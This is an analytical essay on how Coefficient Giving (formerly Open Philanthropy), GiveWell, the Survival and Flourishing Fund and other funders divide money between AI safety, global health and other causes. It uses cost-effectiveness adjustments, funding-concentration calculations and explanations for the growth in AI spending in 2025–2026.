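A review in global health is an example of such a link. In 2022, Open Philanthropy and GiveWell each estimated the cost-effectiveness of a sample of the other's grants and compared their methods. GiveWell discounted uncertain evidence more heavily but counted more indirect benefits, such as higher income after a health programme. Overall, the same grants looked 18% more cost-effective under Open Philanthropy's methods than under GiveWell's. Open Philanthropy therefore multiplied GiveWell's estimates by 1.18, which it called a "fudge factor", before comparing them with its own.

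The two organisations repeated the exercise with new grants in 2025. Coefficient Giving reports that they still agreed closely about GiveWell's grants, for which its estimates were 1.11 times GiveWell's. They disagreed much more about Coefficient Giving's grants, many of which support policy work or research that will probably fail but could do a great deal of good. Coefficient Giving's estimates for those grants were about three times GiveWell's, up from 1.27 times in 2022. It gave equal weight to both organisations' researchers and raised the fudge factor to 1.6.

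Another correction came from a separate check in 2024. Coefficient Giving gives health benefits 25% more weight than GiveWell does, relative to gains in income, so GiveWell's grants look better in its units when more of their benefit comes from health. It had assumed that the share was 50%, but a sample of grants and conversations with GiveWell's staff suggested 77%. If the extra weight applies in proportion to the health share, the whole adjustment works out as follows:

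| | Before | After | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fudge factor | 1.18 | 1.6 | 36% |
| Extra weight for health | 1 + 0.25 × 0.50 = 1.125 | 1 + 0.25 × 0.77 = 1.193 | 6% |
| Combined adjustment | 1.33 | 1.91 | 44% |

The 44% matches the increase Coefficient Giving published. Most of it came from the comparison of grants, and the health share added only a little.

Under the new adjustment, GiveWell's last grants met Coefficient Giving's funding bar. For 2026, GiveWell expected to fund programmes down to about 9 times its own benchmark, which the new adjustment converts to about 2,000x in Coefficient Giving's units, the same as the bar. Under the old adjustment, those programmes would have come to about 1,390x, roughly 30% short, and GiveWell's last grants would have needed to reach about 13 times its benchmark to qualify. Coefficient Giving's main stated reason for allocating $175 million in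 December 2025 was to equalise the value of the last dollar across the two organisations.

A modest revision can shift a lot of money here because Coefficient Giving thinks the value of GiveWell's grants falls slowly as its spending grows. If many possible grants are almost equally good, a small change in the adjustment can move many of them over the funding bar. The same change would affect only a few grants in a field where the best are far better than the rest.

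An outsider can follow every step because Coefficient Giving and GiveWell both quantify the results of grants, Coefficient Giving had published the bar that grants must clear, and the post announcing the allocation gave the old and new adjustments. None of this was available for the AI reviews. Carlsmith and his reviewers estimated the chance of a catastrophe, but AI safety grant proposals have no agreed score that depends on that chance. Coefficient Giving ranks those proposals largely by judgment, so even a staff member who accepted a reviewer's lower estimate would have no rule for deciding which grants to drop.

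The account comes only from Coefficient Giving, which also gives other reasons for the larger allocation. GiveWell raised $307 million from other donors in 2024 instead of the $421 million it had projected, which left better opportunities unfunded. Good Ventures also wanted to spend faster, and GiveWell offered a quick way to do it. Coefficient Giving did not say what it would have given under the old adjustment, so nobody can tell how much of the $175 million resulted from the review.

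The estimates may also be poor. The disagreement over Coefficient Giving's own grants grew from 1.27 times to about three times, but different researchers examined different grants in the two years, and much of the change may come from which grants they picked. GiveWell puts less weight on such comparisons. Still, the review led Coefficient Giving to rate its own grants less favourably against another organisation's, which is some evidence that it did more than confirm what the staff already thought.

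### Whether a contest can be worth its cost anyway

Contests can be worth their cost even if most of them change nothing. Open Philanthropy's prizes, including the one for FRI, cost $300,000. Suppose a successful challenge would have made Open Philanthropy's AI grants do 20% more good for a year. On a budget of $168 million, that improvement would be worth about $34 million in grants, so the prizes would be good value if they had even a 1% chance of producing it. Even if four or five such contests in a row changed no grants, they could still have been worth holding.

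Besides the prize money, the contest took up staff time at an organisation where staff were already a bottleneck. If all 135 entries had run to the recommended 5,000 words, one person reading at 250 words a minute would have needed about 45 hours to read them once, before any discussion. The Future Fund's design was better in one respect, because it would have paid the largest prizes only if the fund's beliefs had moved far enough to matter. Beckstead and colleagues also wanted to test the claim that experts could easily refute worries about AI but had no reason to bother.

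Contests can benefit people other than the funder. Chow and colleagues later turned their essay into an academic paper with new evidence, and Cohen wrote an updated version of his with a co-author. Other funders and researchers can use this work, though showing that they have would require evidence from their own decisions. These benefits support contests as a way of paying for research, but they don't show that the contest protected Open Philanthropy from its own mistakes.

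A better test would have required little more than recording the judges' estimates again after the contest. Schukraft and Favaloro published the range of estimates from before it, and a matching range afterwards would have shown whether the most and least worried judges had moved closer together. An average, or each judge's anonymous estimates, would also have shown which way their views had moved.

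News about AI could also have changed the judges' minds between March and September 2023, so comparing their estimates before and after would not isolate the essays' effect. The judges had to choose at least 24 finalists. Open Philanthropy could have given each judge those essays in a different random order and asked for a new estimate after each one. Comparing judges who had read an essay with judges who had not yet reached it would separate its effect from the news.

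Linking the staff's beliefs to funding would have required a second record. Before the judging began, the staff could have written down their planned AI budget for the next two years and ranked the grants closest to the funding bar. Afterwards, they could have done both again and published the change in the budget, along with the number and total value of grants that had crossed the bar, without naming applicants.

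## Whether having more funders spread the money differently

The Future Fund was a poor hedge against a fall in Good Ventures' wealth, but having several funders can also protect a field against mistakes of judgment. Suppose each funder has a 50% chance of wrongly rejecting a project. If three funders judge independently, the chance that all of them reject it is 12.5%. If all three follow the same advisers, the chance stays at 50%.

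Having more independent funders means fewer good projects are missed, but it also makes harmful grants more likely, unless the funders can talk each other out of mistakes. If each of five independent funders has a 10% chance of backing a project that would do harm, the chance that at least one of them backs it is 41%.

The hedge works only if the funders judge grants differently and don't all draw on the same source of money. If it works, grant data should show less concentrated funding and some recipients that the largest funder would not have chosen.

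### How SFF turns several opinions into grants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) tries to gather varied judgments about how to spend one funder's money. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes a round in which twelve recommenders advised the funder, Jaan Tallinn. In the S-process, short for "simulation process", each recommender draws a curve for every application, showing how much good the next dollar would do at each level of funding. Tallinn draws similar curves for the recommenders, showing how much he values letting each of them direct another dollar. Software combines the curves into proposed grants, which he can adjust.

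Suppose a recommender has $150,000 to divide between two projects. The first dollar to project A is worth 10 points, and the value of each additional dollar falls linearly, reaching zero at $200,000. The first dollar to project B is worth 6 points, and the value falls linearly to zero at $300,000. The first $80,000 goes to A. After that, another dollar to A is worth 6 points, the same as B's first dollar. Of the remaining $70,000, A gets $20,000 and B gets $50,000, which leaves the next dollar worth 5 points at either project.

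A second recommender who considers A worthless can't block its $100,000. A committee that averaged the two recommenders' scores would value A's first dollar at only 5 points and might fund B first. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2-process recommendations announcement* notes that the method favours projects that excite at least one recommender over projects that all recommenders agree on. The method is therefore good for hedging against missed opportunities but weaker at stopping harmful grants.

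The recommenders are not fully independent, because they discuss applications and revise their curves as the round goes on. They also have little time. *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), written by a recommender in four SFF rounds, reports more than 200 applications in the latest round and an official commitment of 30 hours. That is less than nine minutes per application, though this recommender spent longer. Recommenders in a hurry are more likely to rely on an applicant's reputation, and an applicant may have the same reputation with all of them.

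Regranting delegates the choice more completely because a regrantor doesn't have to compete with other recommenders for the money. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) version, Tallinn or an SFF adviser selects "speculators", who approve quick grants before a round. Over 95% of the applications that recommenders evaluated in past rounds had already won one of these grants, according to SFF, so almost every project had to convince a speculator first.

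Lightcone Commons uses the S-process for several funders at once and also lets them give budgets to individual grantors. If a grantor gives a project $10,000 and the next round awards it $50,000, the first $10,000 of the award refills the grantor's budget (Habryka, *Lightcone Commons*, 2026). The project receives $50,000 in total, but an analyst who adds both records would count $60,000.

In each of these arrangements, the donor still decides whose judgment counts. SFF's 2025 round had six recommenders in its Main Track, three in a Freedom Track concerned with concentrations of authority, and three in a Fairness Track concerned with empowering disadvantaged people. SFF had expected each specialised track to direct between $2 million and $4 million, but the Freedom recommenders directed $14.0 million and the Fairness recommenders $1.8 million. Since Tallinn's curves determine how much each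 recommender can direct, much of that gap probably reflects his preferences. SFF also had fewer sources of money than before, down from three in the second half of 2021 to one in 2025, while the number of recommenders doubled from six to twelve.

### What a split by cause can reveal

An outside analysis of the 2025 round sorted the 89 recommended organisations by cause, mostly from their websites:

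| Cause | Best estimate | Share of about $34 million |
|---|---|---|
| AI | $29.4 million | 86% |
| Biosecurity | $2.6 million | 7% |
| Other catastrophic risks | $0.2 million | Under 1% |
| Various | $2.1 million | 6% |

Because some organisations work on more than one cause, the AI figure is the midpoint between counting only those that clearly specialise in AI ($28.2 million) and adding the full amount for every group that does some AI work ($30.6 million). That puts the AI share between 82% and 89%, if the classifications are right. In a rougher classification of the 2024 round, about $15 million of $21 million (71%) had an AI label, but nearly $3 million had no clear label. AI's share may therefore have risen by between two and fifteen percentage points.

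This split shows that SFF does little to hedge against the belief that AI is the most important cause. It can't show whether SFF hedges against particular beliefs about how to make AI safe. For that, the amounts from each track are more useful. Five of the larger recipients, all working on AI or supporting people who do, received the following recommendations, in thousands of dollars:

| Recipient | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Average of all recommenders |
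|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | 46 | 1,561 | 0 | 0 |
| AI Futures Project | 1,530 | 361 | 0 | 144 |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | 1,245 | 26 | 0 | 40 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | 0 | 7 | 318 | 431 |
| FAR.AI | 63 | 10 | 170 | 676 |

The last column comes from a simulated recommender whose curves are the average of everyone's. FAR.AI got about three-quarters of its money from this simulated recommender, which suggests moderate support from many people, while MIRI got almost all of its money from the Freedom Track. Different recommenders could therefore have produced a very different list of AI grants with the same 86% share.

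The table probably exaggerates how much the tracks disagreed. Once one recommender has funded a project, the others have less reason to add to it, so they spend their money elsewhere even if they like it. MIRI's president, Nate Soares, was also a Main Track recommender, and in 2021 SFF did not let recommenders fund organisations with which they had a conflict of interest. If that rule still applied, the Main Track's low figure for MIRI is little evidence of what its recommenders thought of the institute.

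AI's share could also fall without SFF's assumptions about AI becoming more varied. For 2026, SFF added separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, with $2 million to $4 million each. Tallinn is the only funder of these rounds too, though each has its own recommenders. If the new rounds received $9 million of a $30 million total and the existing rounds kept the 2025 split, AI's share would fall to about 60%. That would hedge between causes, but the AI money could still go to the same groups.

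### How concentrated the money is

SFF's $35 million was about 6% of the 2025 funding listed in the first edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. Even if Coefficient Giving would have sent all of that money elsewhere, SFF's choices changed where only about 6% of the total went.

A common way to measure concentration is to square each funder's share of total funding and add the squares. The result is 1 if one funder gives all the money and 0.25 if four funders give equal amounts. Dividing 1 by the result gives the number of equal-sized funders that would produce the same concentration.

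| | 2025 | Expected 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1,000 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| SFF | $35 million | $30 million |
| All other listed funders | $29 million | $50 million |
| Total | $554 million | $1,780 million |
| Coefficient Giving's share | 72% | 56% |
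| Sum of squared shares | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| Equivalent number of equal funders | 1.8 | 2.6 |

The money became less concentrated even though Coefficient Giving's contribution grew by $600 million, because the other funders' combined giving grew faster. One new funder, the OpenAI Foundation, accounts for about two-thirds of the fall in the sum. Without the foundation, the 2026 sum would be 0.48.

These inputs are estimates, and some are little more than guesses. The $350 million for Longview came from doubling its growth in the first half of the year. By November, Manifund had cut that estimate to $200 million, raised SFF's to $64 million and added $100 million for the Astralis Foundation. With these figures, Coefficient Giving's expected share is 54% and the sum of squared shares falls to 0.33, about the same as for three equal funders. Some of the extra variety in 2026 comes from listing Astralis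 only for that year, although it was already giving in 2025.

The 2025 figure is uncertain too. Moore (2026), in *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*, puts Longview at about $30 million for the year, half the bulletin's number, perhaps because he counts only money that passed through an organisation's own accounts. Using his figure raises the 2025 sum from 0.54 to 0.59. The first edition has no 2026 estimate for the LTFF or the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. If together they gave about $13 million, as they did in 2025, the 2026 sum would fall only to 0.37.

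Some rows overlap, as when Coefficient Giving funds BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that makes its own grants. Small transfers hardly affect the result because the largest rows determine most of it. For example, deleting Lightcone Commons changes the 2026 sum by less than 0.01.

Small funders look much more important when measured by the number of grants than by the amount of money. The November edition gives both figures for five funders that made grants in 2025. Coefficient Giving made 232 of their 511 grants, or 45%, but supplied 89% of the money. Manifund's platform accounted for 144 grants totalling $6 million. Someone who needs $40,000 to start a project may already have several decision-makers to approach, while an organisation that needs $10 million a year has very few.

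More funders don't necessarily bring more AI safety money. Moore estimates that giving through effective altruism's wider network, excluding Coefficient Giving and GiveWell, rose from about $340 million in 2024 to about $490 million in 2025, while the share going to catastrophic risks fell from 30% to 20%. Catastrophic risks therefore received roughly $100 million in both years. His figures omit Macroscopic and some other AI funders, and he rounds the shares heavily. Still, most of the growth among the organisations he counts seems to have gone to other causes, especially global health and climate change.

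### Whether the funders judge independently

The easiest check is to count the recipients the funders share. FAR.AI, MATS and Timaeus all appear in SFF's 2025 recommendations and have also received money from Coefficient Giving. But this count can't establish whether the funders chose independently or one copied the other, because independent funders will often agree on a strong organisation, and funders who talk to each other may deliberately divide the field between them.

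In Lightcone Commons, two funders who want the same project split its cost in proportion to their total budgets. Suppose one funder has $10 million and would give a project up to $100,000, while another has $5 million and would give it up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 two to one, and the smaller funder pays the last $50,000. The larger funder saves about $33,000, which it can spend on the next project on its list. If both funders had the same list, together they would make the same grants as a single funder with $15 million, so adding a funder changes who gets the money only if the new funder's ranking is different.

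Better evidence would come from projects that one funder rejected and another then supported. Funders rarely publish rejections, but Lightcone Commons has imported recent applications from the LTFF and Manifund. Its participants could therefore compare decisions on the same proposals and publish the results without naming applicants.

An analyst can run a rougher test by comparing a newer funder's grants with those that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) simulated. *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) shows how SFF's recommenders' curves would have divided another $5 million or $15 million. METR, which tests what AI models can do, would have received $220,000 more in the smaller simulation and $1.21 million more in the larger one. If the newer funder's grants closely matched the simulated ones, it would have added money but little new judgment,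 whether it agreed with SFF's recommenders by coincidence or followed their published advice.

The same people also judge for several funders. Soares and Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, were recommenders in SFF's 2025 round and are evaluators for the first round of Lightcone Commons. Caleb Parikh, another evaluator, runs both the LTFF and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, each of which plans to contribute about $2 million to the Lightcone Commons round. An analyst who counts these funders separately would overstate the number of independent opinions, although Habryka also lets donors bring their own evaluators.

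The funders are also linked financially. SFF's 2024 round distributed $530,000 to the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, $522,000 to Longview and $90,000 to Manifund. Tallinn's $10 million for Lightcone Commons depends on other funders contributing another $10 million, and he and Moskovitz account for about 60% of the tentative $24 million total. In SFF's 2025 round, about $9.7 million of the $34.3 million consisted of matching pledges, which recipients can collect only if they raise money from other donors. SFF wants these pledges to attract a wider range of donors, and the pledges also make SFF's final payments depend partly on what those donors decide.

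Coefficient Giving's move to many donors diversifies who supplies the money more than who chooses the recipients. In 2025, the amount it directed for donors other than Good Ventures more than doubled, to about a fifth of its total. If the same fraction of its AI money had come from many small donors, the 2025 sum of squares, calculated by who supplied the money, would fall from 0.54 to 0.35. But Coefficient Giving's staff would still have selected or proposed most of the grants. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* notes that dozens of philanthropists across the field also rely on a few advisers.

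### Shared dependence on AI wealth

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI, is the only large funder on the 2026 list that is new to the field. Its "AI resilience" programme covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and young people's use of AI as well as the safety of AI models, so the $250 million in the table is probably too high for AI safety alone. The foundation has its own staff and money, but it is not entirely separate from the existing funders. TNW reports that it hired Jacob Trefethen from Coefficient Giving to lead its work on AI for disease prevention, and that the two organisations exchange information.

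The foundation's money also depends on the success of OpenAI, whose products AI safety researchers examine. The foundation may hold different opinions from Coefficient Giving, but because it owns part of OpenAI, it has less reason to support research that could damage the company. This makes it a weak hedge against the possibility that funders trust AI companies too much.

Much more money of this kind may follow. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees have about $370 billion in philanthropic assets. Giving away 10% a year would produce $37 billion, roughly twenty times the bulletin's total for 2026. If 5% of that went to AI safety, it would exceed the 2026 total, and more than half of the field's money would come from shares in two companies. The sum of squares could still fall, because hundreds of employees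 would each count as a separate funder.

TNW argues that a fall in AI share prices would cut the budget for scrutinising AI just when scrutiny was most needed. That could happen if prices fell after a serious accident or because competition had destroyed profits. But if prices fell because AI had turned out to be much less capable than investors expected, the field would probably need less money. Dependence on AI wealth therefore gives AI safety some protection against overestimating how fast AI will advance, but none against a crash in which the companies lose their value while their systems remain dangerous.

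## Other explanations for the shifts in spending

AI safety spending rises when a funder's budget grows or when the funder gives AI a larger share of it. Hedging between causes affects the share. At Coefficient Giving, both the budget and AI's share grew in 2025, and several factors unrelated to hedging could have changed either one.

### A larger budget or a larger share

Let *A* be AI spending, *T* total spending and *s* AI's share, so that *A* = *sT*. Between two years, the change in *A* is:

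Δ*A* = (average *T*) × Δ*s* + (average *s*) × Δ*T*

The term with Δ*s* measures the effect of the changed share, and the term with Δ*T* measures the effect of the changed budget. Some growth comes from giving AI a larger share of the extra money, and using averages splits that growth equally between the two effects.

AI commitments rose by $183 million, from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025. Open Philanthropy's *Press kit* puts total giving in 2024 at over $640 million. That fits the later statement that giving grew by more than 50% to just over $1 billion, which implies a 2024 total of at most about $667 million. With totals of $640 million and $1,000 million, AI's share rose from 26.3% to 35.1%. The larger share then accounts for $73 million of the increase (the average total of $820 million × 0.0885), and the larger budget accounts for $110 million (the average share of 0.307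 × $360 million). With a 2024 total of $667 million, the larger share accounts for $83 million and the larger budget for $100 million.

Donors other than Good Ventures supplied about 15% of the money in 2024 and about 20% in 2025, and much of it could never have gone to AI. The second row of the table therefore excludes their money from the totals and assumes that Good Ventures paid for all the AI grants. The rows for 2026 use $1 billion for AI and the two totals worked out earlier, which differ in how they count GiveWell's $1 billion.

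| Years | Total ($ million) | Rise due to AI's share | Rise due to the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 to 2025 | 640 to 1,000 | $73 million | $110 million |
| 2024 to 2025, Good Ventures only | 544 to 800 | $87 million | $96 million |
| 2025 to 2026, GiveWell's full commitment | 1,000 to 2,630 | $53 million | $596 million |
| 2025 to 2026, GiveWell's grants so far | 1,000 to 2,003 | $223 million | $426 million |

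A larger budget explains more than half of the growth in every row, and over 90% in the third. Published running totals don't show which 2026 row is better. Some time after March 2026, Coefficient Giving's home page listed over $5 billion directed since 2014, and its media page now lists over $8 billion. Allowing for rounding, the increase could be between $2 billion and $4 billion.

Nearly all of the gain in AI's share of the budget in 2025 came from the technical AI safety team, whose grants rose from $46 million to $157 million. If both figures are part of the official AI totals, the rest of the AI portfolio grew 59%, from $122 million to $194 million, only slightly faster than the whole budget, which grew 56%.

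Open Philanthropy had already concluded that its technical spending in 2024 was too slow. It blamed difficulty in hiring senior people and disappointment with earlier grants, and said it was "playing catchup". Catching up raises AI's share of spending even if nobody has changed the intended split between causes.

The budget effect can also reflect judgments about AI. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy was considering whether to advise Good Ventures to spend significantly faster because of the risks from AI. If Good Ventures enlarged its whole budget partly for that reason, the formula counts the result as scale, even though a belief about AI helped cause it.

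The official figures may also leave out some AI money. Coefficient Giving's *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026) reports over $400 million in grants for people and farm animals in 2025. With AI and biosecurity added, the sum is about $816 million, leaving up to about $184 million for everything else. Some of that may have gone to AI policy work that the official AI figure excludes. If those policy grants grew faster than the total, AI's share rose by more than the table implies.

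### What each cause would look like in the grants

A divided budget should keep each worldview near its intended share. The 2023 essay contest, if it worked, should have reduced AI spending. The rival causes should leave different patterns:

| Cause | Pattern to look for |
|---|---|
| Richer donors | All causes grow, and global health grows most |
| A wish to spend faster | Giving grows faster than assets |
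| Shorter AI timelines | AI grows faster than other catastrophic risks |
| Expected gifts from AI wealth | Giving rises before the gifts arrive, and follows the value of AI companies |
| More staff | Growth follows hiring, team by team |
| More fundable projects | AI grants grow although the funding bar stays where it was |
| The founders' preferences | Particular kinds of grant stop, whatever the staff recommend |

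### Wealth and the wish to spend it

Good Ventures' available assets rose by roughly 50% between the end of 2023 and December 2025. This should increase global health spending the most, because many possible global health grants lie just below the funding bar. Instead, AI commitments more than doubled in 2025 while everything else grew by about 38%, and the global health bar fell only from about 2,100x to about 2,000x. Coefficient Giving says the bar fell so little partly because its newer programmes, such as those on economic growth and lead poisoning, had found better grants. Greater wealth can therefore explain the growth in total commitments in 2025 but not the growth in AI's share.

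The 2026 pattern is much closer to what greater wealth would produce. Coefficient Giving halved its funding bar for global health and raised GiveWell's allocation almost sixfold, while AI's share of commitments rose by only about three percentage points.

Over a longer period, wealth explains less of the increase in giving than the 50% rise in assets suggests. Berger reported in March 2024 that assets were still about 25% below their level at the end of 2021, so a 50% rise from there puts them only about 12% above that level. Yet annual giving rose from about $400 million to more than $1 billion, of which Good Ventures supplied about $800 million. The foundation roughly doubled its giving on nearly the same wealth, which suggests that it is spending a larger share of its wealth each year.

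Good Ventures' founders aim to give the money away in their lifetimes, and the foundation wrote in 2024 that it was working toward a "spend-down" rate. Spending $800 million a year would use 3.8% of the $21 billion that Forbes India attributed to Moskovitz and the foundation in late 2025. If giving in 2026 came to $2.0 billion, the lower of the two estimates, and other donors again supplied a fifth, Good Ventures would spend $1.6 billion, or 7.6% of the same assets. For the rate to stay at 3.8%, the assets would have to double in about a year.

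Moskovitz and Tuna's fortune may have grown a good deal. Coefficient Giving attributes its changed expectations to "extremely volatile assets", without naming them. The best-known candidate, Moskovitz's 2021 investment in Anthropic, is too small to double the fortune by itself. The stake was worth an estimated $500 million in November 2025, so tripling its value would add $1 billion to $21 billion. Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025) also reports that the couple had moved the stake into a nonprofit vehicle, whose returns will go back into philanthropy. Tuna told Forbes India that they did this partly to dispel any perception of a conflict of interest.

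Wanting to spend faster doesn't directly affect how a funder should divide its money, but in practice it tends to increase the share going to GiveWell's programmes, which need little staff time. An analyst could mistake that increase for a stronger commitment to near-term causes.

### Shorter timelines and expected gifts

In Coefficient Giving's annual letter, Berger recalls initially doubting that work on AI risk was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought. He admits that for several years he half expected progress to slow, and that people with short timelines have predicted better than he did. Colleagues who run the AI programme report a similar change of mind, based on the speed of progress, the rise of coding agents and the revenue of AI companies.

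If shorter timelines drove the spending, AI safety funding should have grown faster than biosecurity funding. In 2025 it did not, and by September 2026 biosecurity funding had already more than doubled again. The comparison is imperfect because more capable AI could help people make biological weapons, which would raise the value of biosecurity grants too.

An older decision fits the 2025 figures better. In March 2024 Berger announced that Open Philanthropy aimed to roughly double its spending on catastrophic risks over the next few years, if it could find good enough grants. That aim came out of the budget review that had begun in late 2022. Commitments to AI and biosecurity together then rose from $198 million in 2024 to $416 million in 2025. The announcement is the best evidence of a deliberate change in priority, and it predates much of the AI progress that Coefficient Giving now cites.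 But it gave no baseline or yearly targets, so a wide range of later totals would have matched it.

The same review affected at least one other decision. In March 2023 Open Philanthropy was about to look for someone to run its work on lead poisoning, but held off because it didn't know what budgets the review would leave. It gave the work its own budget line six months later, and Berger considers the delay a mistake. The delay would barely show in a yearly total for global health, but Berger explains why it happened and how long it lasted. He expected to revisit the division of money before the end of 2026, which would give analysts another dated decision to test.

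Timelines are also a weak explanation for the surge in 2026. Berger already took short timelines seriously in March 2026, when he still doubted that AI giving would rise dramatically that year. His timelines may have shortened again after March, but staff certainly sped up the approval process in the spring, and expectations of new money rose over the following months.

Coefficient Giving also hedges within its AI work. One team plans for transformative AI within the next few years, while Coefficient Giving says its other teams "hedge across different possible timelines". The grant databases don't record the timeline each project assumes. An analyst could instead check whether grants are getting shorter, as they should if the funder expects less time. Redwood Research's latest funding covers two years and Epoch AI's covers three, but two grants are too few to establish a trend.

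Much of the expected money would come from Anthropic. The company was worth $380 billion in February 2026, and its seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their wealth. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* values the pledges at about $37.8 billion, assuming each co-founder owns about 1.8% of the company. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that the company has also pledged 5% of its shares and that nonprofits are preparing to expand. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) links a possible $40 billion a year to two share listings. On Transformer's figures, a 10% fall in Anthropic's value would cut the pledges' value by about $3.8 billion, more than Coefficient Giving is likely to give in 2026.

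Funders have two reasons to spend now if other people may give later. Future donors will fund many of the best opportunities, so a dollar should do more good before they arrive. Organisations also need time to hire and plan so that they can use the later money well. A hedge would not make this year's grants depend on the price of AI shares.

The order of events fits this explanation, which Coefficient Giving put first in July. Anthropic completed its funding round in February, between Coefficient Giving's December promise to GiveWell and the much larger one in July. But many other things happened in those seven months, and one rise can't show that giving follows share prices. A sharp fall in AI share prices, followed by smaller commitments, would be much better evidence.

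One funder's expected wealth can loosen another's standards, as happened at Open Philanthropy before FTX collapsed. Open Philanthropy helped pay for Wytham Abbey, an event venue in Oxford, while FTX was making huge commitments to the same field. Berger wrote that these commitments made money look more abundant and lowered Open Philanthropy's bar for grants. After the collapse, the grant would no longer have qualified, and Open Philanthropy asked the owner to sell the building.

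Coefficient Giving's explanations for its recent growth are also partly meant to persuade. The September 2026 post that stresses urgency advertises jobs and invites people to found new organisations, and the July post encourages other donors to give. Berger's admissions that Open Philanthropy hired too slowly and underspent on technical work are more credible because they are embarrassing, but they also support the case for spending more now.

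### Staff, procedures and fundable projects

Berger wrote in 2024 that grantmaking on catastrophic risks grew more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022, while the staff working on it only doubled. Public tallies don't show a rise of that size, so his statement is the only evidence for it. If he is right, a staff shortage did not prevent very fast growth in those years, though it may have made the grant decisions worse.

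Open Philanthropy grew from just over 100 staff to nearly 150 in 2024, but its giving fell from more than $750 million in 2023 to about $640 million. Giving rose by 56% the year after. It is plausible that hiring increases giving about a year later, since new staff have to learn a field before they can recommend much funding, but one rise after one wave of hiring is weak evidence.

The technical AI safety team is a closer match. Open Philanthropy had searched for a senior outsider to lead it but failed to find one, and Peter Favaloro, already on staff, took over in late 2024. His team then published a call for proposals, through which it aimed to give out at least $40 million, and its grants for 2025 reached $157 million. The team whose leadership had changed therefore produced nearly all of the rise in AI's share. But better AI models were making experiments more useful at the same time,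 so the change in leadership doesn't explain the whole increase.

The growth in 2025 came mainly from making more grants. The technical team made over 200, worth less than $800,000 on average, which is about the average for all of Open Philanthropy's grants in 2024. In 2026 the grants became much larger. Staff shortened their investigations, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. Such changes can let an organisation commit far more money in a year without changing its view of which cause matters most.

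The supply of good projects was also growing. Berger estimated in 2024 that the catastrophic-risk projects above the bar had been increasing by around 50% a year, though he saw early signs of a slowdown. At that rate, $168 million of AI grants in 2024 would grow to $252 million in 2025 and $378 million in 2026. Growth in supply could explain $84 million of the $183 million increase in 2025, but only about a quarter of the total increase from 2024 to 2026. Supply may have grown faster than he estimated, or the bar may have fallen. Outsiders can't tell which, because Coefficient Giving doesn't publish a numerical bar for AI or a list of the proposals it rejects.

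Earlier grants created part of this supply of trained people. Open Philanthropy made its first grant to the programme that became MATS in 2019, for $250,000. The first cohort under the new name had five fellows. MATS now trains around 100 people at a time and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. If a hedge had held back such grants in 2019, its largest effect on AI spending might have come several years later, when fewer trained people would have been applying for money.

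### The founders' choices and the 2024 withdrawals

Tuna and Moskovitz can also change the grants without any new evidence about costs or risks. Berger reported in March 2024 that both had become more involved, especially Tuna. Some decisions that staff would recently have made alone would now reflect the couple's views.

Later that year Good Ventures announced it was leaving a handful of smaller areas. They made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one field. On a budget of $640 million, that is under $32 million a year, which ordinary variation in the totals could easily hide. Good Ventures also stopped entering new causes by default. It said that so many strategies had stretched its leaders too thin, and that it wanted to concentrate on work in which they felt "more bought in". It said the decision was its own, not that of Open Philanthropy's staff.

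The statement did not name the areas. A staff member at the research organisation Rethink Priorities identified two of them as farmed invertebrates, such as shrimp and insects, and wild animals. In *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*, this person wrote that Good Ventures' money had supported much of the organisation's work over the previous 18 months. Good Ventures also declined to fund research on digital minds, meaning research on whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally. Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore that subject.

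| Area | What happened next |
|---|---|
| Farmed insects | The Navigation Fund, another philanthropic funder, promised to sustain Rethink Priorities' work through 2026 |
| Other invertebrates and wild animals | Rethink Priorities had no secure replacement |
| Digital minds | Rethink Priorities found some money but no long-term commitment; Good Ventures became open to funding the subject again in October 2025 |

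Rethink Priorities was asking for donations when it described these losses, so it had a reason to emphasise them. Its staff member also called the estimate for digital minds speculative. An analyst can check the losses in animal work independently by searching the titles and recipients in the grant record for insects, shrimp and wild animals before and after the announcement, allowing for final grants that wound the work down. If the founders' preferences were the cause, these grants should stop while other animal welfare grants continue. A general shortage of money would have reduced both.

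The withdrawals hardly changed how money was divided between the main worldviews. Good Ventures kept its farm animal welfare budget and planned to spend the freed money on other work in the same field. But the hedge within that field became narrower. Insects and wild animals are so numerous that, if their suffering matters even slightly, helping them could do more good than any campaign for hens. Worldview diversification was meant to reserve some money for possibilities like this.

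Good Ventures hoped that other donors would take over funding the work and give the fields a broader base of support. Having more independent funders would then replace the divided budget as a hedge. This partly worked for farmed insects, because the Navigation Fund stepped in. But Rethink Priorities' projects on wild animals and other invertebrates lost Good Ventures' support before anyone else had promised to fund them.
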